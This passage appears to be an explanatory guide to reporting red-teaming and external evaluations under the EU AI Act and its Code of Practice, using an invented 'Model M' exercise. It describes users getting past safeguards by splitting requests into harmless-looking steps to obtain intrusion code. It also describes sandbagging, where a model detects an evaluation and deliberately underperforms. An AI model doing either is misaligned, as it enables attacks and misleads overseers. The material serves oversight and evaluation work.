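The law gives companies that build on a model no matching right to read about its adversarial tests. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information they must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture and the technical means of integrating it into a product. The list does not include evaluation results or red teaming. It mentions testing only in an item on "data used for training, testing and validation", which concerns the datasets and where they came from.

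A downstream company does have a more general claim to information under Article 53(1)(b), which requires the provider to give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A known way around the safeguards is arguably a limitation. The claim is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, and a provider could probably satisfy it with a warning that gives no figures.

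The Transparency Chapter lets downstream providers ask for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and signatories must normally answer within 14 days. The legal-research firm that builds on Model M could ask, for example, whether users can get past the safeguards by splitting a request into several parts. The provider might confirm this and recommend a filter on the model's output, without disclosing the file entry or the 1.2 per cent rate. xAI did not sign this chapter, so a customer of xAI could rely only on Article 53 and its own contract.

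### A weak and an adequate entry for Model M

A provider that wanted to disclose little might write this about its exercise:

> In January 2027 we carried out extensive red teaming of Model M for cyber-security risks, using internal experts. The safeguards proved highly robust and blocked 98.8% of attempts. We have addressed the remaining issues.

The AI Office would learn very little from this entry, even though each sentence could be true. The entry leaves out the model version and what counted as an attempt. "Addressed" might mean that engineers fixed the problem and tested the fix, or that someone opened a ticket. The percentage also does not show how many attempts were made, since 988 failures in 1,000 attempts and 247 in 250 are both 98.8 per cent.

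An adequate entry could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether users can obtain working code for breaking into a company's network despite the safeguards |
| Model and dates | Third release candidate, with the safeguards planned for launch; 11 to 22 January 2027 |
| Testers | 50 employees with professional security experience, none of whom worked on the safeguards; no outside testers |
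| Access and effort | Ordinary chat access; 20 attempts per tester, up to two hours each |
| Attempt | One new conversation of up to 30 messages |
| Success | Code that breaks into a test network, either as written or after a repair of up to five lines; two reviewers scored each attempt separately and agreed on 991 |
| Result | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% (95% interval: 0.7% to 2.1%, treating attempts as independent) |
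| Pattern | Nine successes from splitting the request into harmless-looking steps, three from unrelated methods; five testers achieved all 12 |
| Comparison | 64 successes in 100 attempts with the safeguards off |
| Limitations | No fine-tuning or automated attacks; one small test network |
| Response | New output filter on 2 February; the 12 successful conversations then failed on replay; no repeat of the full exercise yet |
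| Records | Location of the transcripts, scoring sheets and test code |

The rows on success, results and limitations supply the criteria, metrics and limitations that point 1 of Section 2 requires. Those on testers and access describe the measures under point 2. The comparison with the safeguards off shows how much depends on the safeguards, and it matters because the Code generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model under assessment. The response row records a weakness in the retest. Replaying 12 old conversations shows that the filter stops those conversations, but a tester who changed the wording might still succeed.

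Neither the Act nor the Code requires a confidence interval. The Code's glossary does mention adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and agreement between human reviewers as ways of showing that a result is accurate within the test setting. An interval is a compact way of reporting how much the sample size limits a result. The one in the table comes from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions:

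(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.012; n is the number of attempts, 1,000; and z is 1.96, for 95 per cent confidence. The formula gives a centre of 1.39 per cent and a margin of 0.70 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. If the provider repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 3 successes in 250 attempts, the observed rate would be the same but the interval would be wider, from about 0.4 to 3.5 per cent. A simpler textbook formula gives 0.5 to 1.9 per cent for Model M, but it is less reliable when successes are rare.

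The calculation assumes that the 1,000 attempts were independent, which is doubtful. Each tester made 20 attempts and probably reused ideas that had nearly worked, and five people made all the successful attempts. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per tester and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. If ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 0.5 to 3.0 per cent. The provider should record who made each attempt so that the AI Office can check the correction.

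A low success rate per attempt can also give a false impression of safety, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1.2 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At the two ends of the original interval, that chance is about 50 and 88 per cent. These figures are only rough because real attempts are not independent, but they show why the definition of an attempt belongs in the file beside the success rate.

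## Reporting the provider's own tests

A signatory explains its adversarial tests to the AI Office in the Model Report. Two measures in the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, determine most of what the explanation must contain. Measure 7.3 covers the tests and their results, and Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for releasing the model. Appendix 3 sets quality standards for the tests.

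These rules are much more specific than Annex XI. But a provider could complete every field and still give the AI Office a mistaken idea of the risk, because the value of the answers depends on how hard the testers tried and which tests the provider chose to run.

### The fields that concern tests

Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and the information needed to interpret them. The table compares the main fields with the record Model M's provider made of its January exercise.

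| Required information | State of Model M's record |
|---|---|
| Results | Complete for this exercise: 12 successes in 1,000 attempts with the safeguards on, 64 in 100 with them off |
| Method, tests and tasks | Mostly complete; needs a fuller description of the test network |
| Scoring | Complete, including the rule on small repairs and the reviewers' rate of agreement |
| Elicitation | Ordinary chat access, without fine-tuning or automated attacks |
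| Comparison with human baselines (where applicable), other model versions and other settings | Safeguards on against safeguards off; no human baseline and no results for earlier versions |
| Risk with safeguards in place compared with risk from the fully elicited model | Incomplete, because nobody fully elicited the model |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs, plus any revealing ones | Available from the stored transcripts |
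| Testers' access and other resources | Access and hours recorded; computing and engineering budgets missing |
| Safeguards, their strength under attack and their limitations | New output filter described, but tested only on 12 old conversations |

The report must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. A success rate is not enough for that estimate, because the provider also needs some idea of how many people would try to misuse Model M for an attack and how much damage they could do with the code they obtained.

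A human baseline shows how people perform on the same task, which helps a reader judge whether the model adds much danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Model M's provider could give the same hacking task to 100 people with little training, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. If 10 of the 50 people with the model succeeded and 2 of the 50 without it did, the uplift would be 16 percentage points. The words "where applicable" let a provider omit the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, would have a developer explain such an omission and offer another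 point of comparison.

Comparing the safeguarded model with the fully elicited one requires a harder test of the unprotected model than the January exercise, in which the testers used only ordinary chat. With hacking tools and more computing time, the unprotected model might succeed in 90 of 100 attempts, and the AI Office would then know that even more depended on the safeguards.

### The reasons for release

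Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable. Signatories usually start from risk tiers, which they define at least partly by what a model can do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, includes an illustrative tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

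The rate of 1.2 per cent cannot show whether Model M has reached such a tier, because it measures the model together with its safeguards. The provider would need to test the model without them, on tasks of known difficulty for human experts. If Model M has reached the tier, the provider has to justify release largely on the strength of the safeguards, and the January exercise becomes central evidence.

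The justification must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and ways around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose Model M's provider had decided that a success rate of up to 5 per cent was acceptable. After correction for repeated attempts by the same testers, the upper end of the estimated range was about 3 per cent, leaving a margin of about 2 percentage points. That would be too small if skilled attackers succeeded twice as often as the provider's employees, because the rate could then be 6 per cent.

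The provider must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For Model M, these might include the publication of a reliable jailbreak or a decision to let the model run code on users' computers. Stating the conditions precisely makes it easier for the AI Office to hold the provider to them later. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say whether they registered such conditions before seeing the results. Measure 7.2 does not require this, so a provider could choose its 5 per cent limit after seeing a result of 1.2 per cent. The signatory's Framework, a separate document describing its risk management, provides a partial check because it must contain the acceptance criteria and the signatory must confirm it before release.

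Finally, the report must explain how the provider reached its decision to proceed and whether outsiders, including any independent external evaluators, influenced it.

### Quality standards for the tests

The standards in Appendix 3 apply to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before release, not to the lighter checks they run at intervals during training. Under Appendix 3.1, evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

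Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. The Code suggests using adequate samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions and inspecting transcripts in detail. Model M's provider used two reviewers for each attempt, which helps, but it did not repeat the exercise.

External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. The Code suggests describing the test environment and how it differs from the real world. Model M's testers attacked one small network. If nobody was defending it, the task may have been easier than breaking into a real company. But a real attacker would not have to stop after two hours. The report should mention both differences because they affect the result in opposite directions.

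Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. It is harder to achieve in red teaming than on a benchmark, because human testers improvise. The provider can still replay stored conversations, preferably several times each, since a language model's output is usually partly random and a prompt that failed once might succeed on a later replay.

The industry's own guidance is similar. In its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists proper elicitation, consistent protocols, suitable controls and baselines, and attention to statistical uncertainty as parts of a valid assessment.

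Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the practices providers already accept. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios and test the model with tools matching those it will have in expected use. If Model M's provider planned to sell it inside a coding assistant that can run programs, an exercise limited to chat would not meet the standard.

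The Code does not specify how skilled the attackers in a cyber scenario should be, but its rules on model theft describe an attacking group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to EUR 1 million and substantial attack infrastructure. Model M's 50 testers worked at most 2,000 hours in total. Ten professionals working full-time would reach that total in about five weeks, and they could pursue one promising approach for weeks instead of starting again every two hours.

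Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under attack, for instance by jailbreaking or fine-tuning. The more the decision to release depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. A provider whose model could not write working attack code even without safeguards could reasonably do little of this testing. Model M writes such code in 64 of 100 attempts, so its provider should test the safeguards extensively. The provider must also consider whether the safeguards will become less effective as attackers share methods that work.

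Under Appendix 3.4, a testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Evidence of this includes a PhD, having developed an established evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team should have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, to the model's internal workings, and to its chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models produce before answering. It also needs enough computing power and engineering help to spot software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

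Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This period includes designing, debugging and analysing an evaluation as well as running the test. Model M's testers attacked the model for 10 business days, so the evaluation could meet the guideline if the provider spent another 10 on preparation and analysis. However, the provider installed the new filter on 2 February, only 19 business days before the release on 1 March, counting the day of installation. A new evaluation of the filter lasting the indicative 20 business days would therefore delay the release slightly.

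The law also limits how much testing the AI Office can demand, because EU measures must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements: an evaluation must provide useful information about the risk, no equally effective evaluation should be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They judge usefulness by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

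Their case study compares three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model the section of code that contains an artificial flaw. BountyBench is closer to an expert's real work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others if the model showed signs of higher risk. Because HonestCyberEval is easy, failing it would be informative, but passing it would be only a weak sign of danger.

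This approach saves effort on weak models, but failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the testers properly elicited the model's capabilities. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not yet know the minimum information an evaluation must provide, or how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective. Model M's provider and the AI Office could therefore disagree in good faith about whether one exercise was enough, although the 64 successes without safeguards are a strong reason to go beyond the tests that take the least effort.

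### Five random samples

A signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. Random selection stops the provider from picking flattering examples, but five is a very small number when successes are rare. For Model M, the probability that five transcripts drawn from 1,000 include none of the 12 successes is:

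(988/1,000) × (987/999) × (986/998) × (985/997) × (984/996) ≈ 0.941

The sample therefore has only about a 5.9 per cent chance of including a success. The provider would have to supply about 220 transcripts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even then, the AI Office might see only the common method of splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. It would need about 630 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three successes that used other methods.

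Five transcripts without a success are also weak evidence of a low success rate. If attackers succeeded 45 per cent of the time, five random attempts would all fail about one time in 20. Five samples are more useful when successes are common. A random sample of five from the 100 attempts without safeguards would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one of the 64 successes. This assumes that the provider treats those 100 attempts as a separate evaluation, but the Code does not say where one evaluation ends and another begins. If the provider pooled all 1,100 attempts, a random sample of five would on average contain fewer than one attempt without safeguards.

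Two further rules in the Code make up for much of this. One requires a signatory to provide any trajectories (step-by-step records of what the model did) that materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk. The 12 successes clearly qualify, so Model M's provider should send all of them, whichever transcripts the random draw selects. But the provider decides which transcripts are material, and it cannot send a success that its reviewers failed to recognise.

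The AI Office can also check the scoring by requesting a "sufficiently large number" of random samples. Suppose the reviewers had mistakenly recorded 30 successes as failures, so that the true total was 42 and the true rate 4.2 per cent. A random sample of 100 from the 988 recorded failures would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those mistakes. But the Office has to decide to ask. Its small evaluation unit is unlikely to request hundreds of transcripts from every exercise, and five uneventful samples give it little reason to ask for more.

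The signatory also draws the samples itself. As a simple safeguard, it could number the attempts and let the AI Office choose which ones to see. The Code does not require this, but it would take almost no extra work.

### How a complete report can mislead

Model Reports are confidential, so most public evidence about reporting problems comes from documents that developers publish. This evidence shows which problems are realistic, though a developer may tell the AI Office more than it tells the public.

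A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of published reports often cannot tell which. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques such as tool use and repeated attempts. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for the other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. For some of the techniques OpenAI listed for GPT-5, it did not specify which tests had used them. The comparison covers models from 2025, and a developer that did not mention elicitation may still have done it. But xAI has signed the safety chapter, so it would have to describe its elicitation in any Model Report.

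Selective reporting is harder for the AI Office to detect. In the phrase "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", the word "relevant" could describe the evaluations or the results. If it describes the evaluations, a provider must report every result from a relevant evaluation. A provider could leave out individual results it considered uninformative if the word describes the results. The first reading fits better with the word "all" and with the duty to compare scores across versions and settings.

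If Model M's provider had run ten separate exercises of 100 attempts each, with the same 1.2 per cent chance of success per attempt, about three of the ten would have produced no successes. The provider could then report only one of those three and truthfully state that the safeguards had withstood 100 attacks. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for a list of every exercise the provider had run, including those it had abandoned. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some developers published results only for models with safeguards applied. Such results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone found a jailbreak after release.

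The tested version may also differ from the one on the market. McCaslin and colleagues mention evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on particular general benchmarks, and warn that similar practices could arise in safety testing. Their standard therefore includes the exact version tested and the safeguards active during the test. The Code requires a description of the versions on the market and a comparison of scores across versions. It does not expressly require the provider to identify the version behind each result, so a careless report could attribute a score to a model on the market when it came from a version that was never released.

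This has already happened to a small extent with the January exercise, which measured the 1.2 per cent success rate before the new filter was added. The provider would need about 600 new, independent attempts with no successes to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is now below 0.5 per cent. It would need to test again if it also retrained the model before launch, since better coding ability could offset some of the filter's benefit.

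A model might also recognise that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise this risk. In a test of safeguards, Model M might refuse more often because the request looks like a safety test, which would make the safeguards appear stronger than they are. Or it might write the attack code because the target is obviously artificial, which would make them appear weaker. The provider may not be able to identify the cause from the transcripts alone. It can look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, although a model may not mention everything that influences its answer, and it can repeat some attempts in a more realistic setting.

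Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations, including that the test task is a fair substitute for the real danger and that the elicitation was adequate. They think many such assumptions cannot yet be justified well. Measure 7.3 requires an explanation of assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, but it has no separate field for assumptions about the tests. Model M's provider could add one to state and justify, for example, the exercise's assumption that real attackers will not fine-tune the model.

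### What public benchmarks cover

Red teaming is expensive, so a provider might be tempted to fill the report with scores from public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how far six well-known benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The researchers used a language model to classify all 194,955 questions. On a sample that human experts also classified, the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

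Most of the questions concerned false statements, unreliable performance or bias. Only 31 tested offensive cyber abilities and 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. A provider could therefore report excellent scores on all six benchmarks while giving the AI Office almost no evidence about loss of control.

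Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions under the Code's four main risks. They assigned 88.2 per cent to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7 per cent to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 per cent to cyber offence and 0.4 per cent to loss of control. The first figure is misleadingly high because it includes every question about false statements and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent of the total, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The researchers devised the grouping themselves because the Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk.

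The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers left out specialised tests, including SecureBio's, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The zeros therefore show gaps in these six benchmarks, not in all the tests that developers run. They are still a good reason for the AI Office to reject a report that relies on general benchmarks. Measure 3.2 already requires methods suited to each risk, as well as open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

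In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose 19 benchmarks closer to the Code's four risks. They reworded each of 1,188 test items in four ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting. They then scored 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of the average.

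Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that responded safely 90 per cent of the time, independently in each of the five versions, would score 90 on average but only 59 in the worst case, because the chance of five safe responses is 0.9^5, or 0.59. Some of the rewritten items also changed what was being tested. In a blind check, 83 per cent of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm. The fall therefore does not prove that particular phrasings expose hidden weaknesses. The worst case is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker who fails can reword the request and try again.

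The Code does not specify whether signatories should report averages or worst cases, and the choice can considerably affect how effective a model's safeguards appear. For Model M, 1.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, but 5 of the 50 testers, or 10 per cent, got past the safeguards at least once.

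## Choosing external testers and reporting their work

Model M's provider used only its own employees for its January exercise. The Act probably allows this, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, normally requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" also test the model before release.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. A firm that specialises in hacking could evaluate Model M for cyber offence but probably not for biological weapons, so the provider may need several evaluators. The Code doesn't set a number of evaluators for each risk, although one of its reporting rules refers to "at least one". The evaluators must also run tests themselves, so a professor who only read the provider's results would not satisfy the appendix.

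External testers do not necessarily have to do red teaming, because the Code also counts benchmarks as model evaluations. The provider could therefore give them a set of fixed questions and keep all the adversarial work for its own staff. That would suit Model M poorly, because the case for releasing it rests largely on safeguards that only employees would have attacked.

### Searching for an evaluator

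A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a risk on which its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. It may also go ahead without them if it searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies, presumably to give them time to prepare, though the Code does not specify what the notice should contain.

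For Model M, a 20-day call followed by an evaluation of the indicative 20 business days would take eight weeks. To release the model on 1 March 2027 as planned, the provider would have to open the call by 4 January, even if it needed no time to compare applicants, negotiate a contract or consider the results. If those steps took six weeks, it would have to open the call by 23 November 2026, and the Christmas holidays are a reason to start even earlier.

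The words "fail to appoint" could cover both a provider that finds no qualified evaluator available and one that offers terms no serious evaluator would accept, such as a week of ordinary chat access and no right to publish. The Code calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office could reject the excuse in the second case. A careful provider would keep the text of its call, the terms it offered, the list of applicants and its reasons for turning each one down.

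A signatory that relies on a failed search for external testers must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how, but the signatory could require a better test result. In the earlier example, Model M's provider accepted a success rate of up to 5 per cent. Suppose it halved that limit because no outsider had checked its work. The upper end of its estimated range, about 3 per cent, would then exceed the new limit of 2.5 per cent, and the provider would have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the release or gather more evidence.

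### Who qualifies

An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it has to see. The Code does not set up an accreditation scheme, so the signatory judges whether an applicant meets these conditions.

The experience requirement could exclude some useful testers. Expert hackers who have never evaluated an AI model might resemble real attackers more closely than anyone else, but they would not qualify on their own. The provider could pair them with an experienced evaluation team. Anyone who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters may also have to pass a background check, because the Code requires these checks for contractors as well as employees.

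### Applying the independence test

The Code's ban on financial, operational or management dependence sets no limit on fees and does not mention free access.

Suppose the provider pays a security firm EUR 150,000 to test Model M. Payment alone cannot disqualify the firm, because under the Code signatories are to supply evaluators with resources such as computing budgets. If the firm earns EUR 15 million a year, the fee is 1 per cent of its revenue and it can afford to lose the client. If it earns EUR 300,000, half its income comes from the company it is judging, and it is hard to call it independent. Whatever its revenue, the firm would not be independent if its fee depended on a favourable report or if the contract allowed the provider to rewrite the conclusions.

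A non-profit that takes no fee but receives free access to the model still relies on developers' cooperation if its main work is testing unreleased models. Developers might not invite it again after a critical report. Counting this reliance as operational dependence would disqualify most experienced evaluators, so a narrower reading makes more sense. Under that reading, an organisation would be operationally dependent if, for example, it ran its other research on the provider's computers. The provider should still tell the AI Office about any free computing credits it gives the non-profit and any donations from the provider's founders or investors.

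A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, passes the financial part of the independence test most easily because it is publicly funded. But where access is voluntary, the institute needs the provider's goodwill. Its government might also prefer a mild report if it wanted the provider to build data centres in the country. The institute would still count as independent under the definition unless the provider gained influence over its conclusions. An institute may also have to keep findings secret for national security reasons, which is compatible with independence but makes its work less useful to the AI Office.

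All three could qualify, depending mostly on facts found in contracts and accounts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk-management standards call for independent review in general terms but give little guidance on how to secure it. It adds that the problem is worse in frontier AI because evaluations are costly and often depend on privileged access.

### How much access evaluators need

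Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same standard that applies to their own test teams. That standard includes access to the model's internal workings "as appropriate", which leaves much open to negotiation.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for external testers. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, so they can study its internal signals and fine-tune it. Testers also receive more information about the model at each level, from minimal to comprehensive.

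The researchers' own proposal matches these levels to three terms in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. If this matching is right, grey-box access should often be the starting point, because under the Code's preamble, appropriate measures should in many cases meet "at least the state of the art". Charnock and colleagues recommend grey-box access for releases with a significant jump in capability. Model M would be such a release if it proved clearly better than its predecessor at finding software flaws.

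Deeper access can help testers find abilities that prompting alone would miss, but it creates security risks. A tester who learns how the safety filters work could leak a way around them, and a tester who works for several developers might carry technical knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, supervised rooms on the provider's premises. They acknowledge that tools for examining a model without exposing its parameters must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

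Before a model is released, signatories to the Code also may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing the testers' inputs and the model's outputs without the testers' express permission. Otherwise, the provider could block each attack as it arrived, and the testers would be measuring a model that changed as they worked.

Because of this rule, the provider may be unable to get random samples from an outside test for the Model Report unless the testers agree. The provider should settle this in the contract, perhaps by letting the testers draw the samples themselves.

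### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.4 contains most of the rules on reporting outside tests, and Measures 7.2 and 7.3 add others. Together they require the following.

| Situation | Contents of the Model Report |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators tested the model | Their available reports; the reasons for choosing them; their access and other resources; whether and how their input influenced the decision to release |
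| No outside evaluator took part because the model is similarly safe or safer | A justification of that claim |
| No outside evaluator took part because the search failed | A justification covering the early search and the prompt notice to evaluators |

Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any "available" reports from external evaluators, so a provider could hire an evaluator to deliver its findings in a meeting and leave nothing in writing. The findings would still have to appear in the Model Report, because Measure 7.3 requires all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and does not limit this to the provider's own tests. But the AI Office would read them in the provider's words.

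The provider must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not independence, which is in the definition of an evaluator instead. A provider could therefore describe a security firm's skills without mentioning that it supplies half the firm's income. The AI Office would have to ask to find out, and its first formal requests, in August 2026, did cover independent external evaluations, among other subjects. It would be simpler for the provider to include the fee, its share of the firm's revenue and any other ties in its explanation.

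The provider needs to be equally candid about its decision to release the model. If outside hackers given a month got past Model M's safeguards in 18 of 400 attempts, they would have succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent in the January exercise. The 95 per cent interval, again treating attempts as independent, would run from about 2.9 to 7.0 per cent, extending above the provider's 5 per cent limit. The provider would have to explain in the report why it still considered the risk acceptable, or what it had changed. Combining the two exercises would give a more reassuring 2.1 per cent but hide the difference between the two groups of testers.

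### Sending information straight to the AI Office

The provider normally describes the outside evaluators' access and resources itself. Under Measure 7.3, it may instead have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office at the same time as the provider delivers the Model Report.

The direct route would let an evaluator state, for example, that it had asked for the version of Model M without safeguards and received it for only three of its 20 days. This could change how the AI Office interprets a low success rate. But the provider chooses whether to use the route, and a provider that restricted access has the least reason to use it. The Code also does not require the provider to show evaluators its own description. Evaluators could ask for a clause that lets them check that description or send their own.

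The route covers access and resources but not findings. The AI Office receives findings through the reports that signatories attach to the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Attaching a report does not imply that the provider agrees with it.

Evaluators should also keep control over the publication of their findings, so Model M's provider could not use the Model Report as a reason to publish an evaluator's work without consent. It is less clear whether the clause gives evaluators a right to publish if their contract forbids it, because Measure 7.4 also leaves existing confidentiality obligations in place. An evaluator that wants to publish should therefore secure that right before it starts work.

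### Access after release

Measure 3.5 separately requires providers to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to models already on the market. This is meant to find risks that appear, or that outsiders first notice, after release. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may require stricter security for that last version or give fewer people access to it.

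| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Similarly safe or safer model; failed search | Similarly safe or safer model |
| Provider's use of test data | No storage or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training on it without permission |
| Protection from retaliation | No specific rule | Yes, if the evaluator meets five conditions |
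| Limit on delaying publication | No specific rule | Normally 30 business days |

A provider that fails to find external testers before release cannot use that as a reason to refuse testers access afterwards. Smaller companies that struggle with either duty may ask the AI Office for support.

Under Measure 3.5, a provider may not retaliate against evaluators by legal or technical means for testing the model or publishing what they find. It could not sue them or close their accounts, for instance. In return, evaluators must not:

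- intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider has expressly permitted it
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, or keep or spread any they come across
- use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings as a threat
- ignore the provider's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses

That procedure must not let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Suppose an evaluator reported a reliable jailbreak for Model M on Monday 7 June 2027. Leaving aside public holidays, the provider could normally hold back publication until 19 July. It could ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A jailbreak that no one knows how to fix might qualify, so the exception could apply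 to some of the most serious findings. The Code doesn't provide an independent referee for disputes about this.

The 30-day limit and the ban on retaliation appear only in Measure 3.5, so someone who tests Model M before its release is not expressly covered by either. An evaluator with weak publication rights could apply for access again after release and try to reproduce the finding, though the released version may differ from the one they tested.

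### How the rule changed during drafting

The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted at the time that the Act did not provide for such outside audits.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have committed signatories to obtaining "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release. The final Code requires only the model evaluations. This narrows the required external work considerably, because the Code's glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include identifying the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. External testers may test whether Model M can write attack code, but the final Code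 does not require them to judge whether a 5 per cent limit was sensible.

The third draft of the Code included a commitment with an exception for models that "can be deemed sufficiently safe", and set out the details in a separate measure. The final version bases this exception on a comparison with a reference model, and adds another for providers that search for external evaluators but fail to find them. For the period after release, the draft commitment referred to "exploratory" external assessments. The final Code specifies which model versions evaluators must receive and how the provider must treat the evaluators.

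According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft required a provider to disclose whether outside input influenced its decisions, but did not require it to seek such input. Measure 7.2 of the final text still requires that disclosure. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters complained that the role of external evaluations remained unclear. The final text partly addresses this by setting out exceptions and qualifications, but the meaning of independence and adequate access is still open.

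### The dispute over mandatory outside testing

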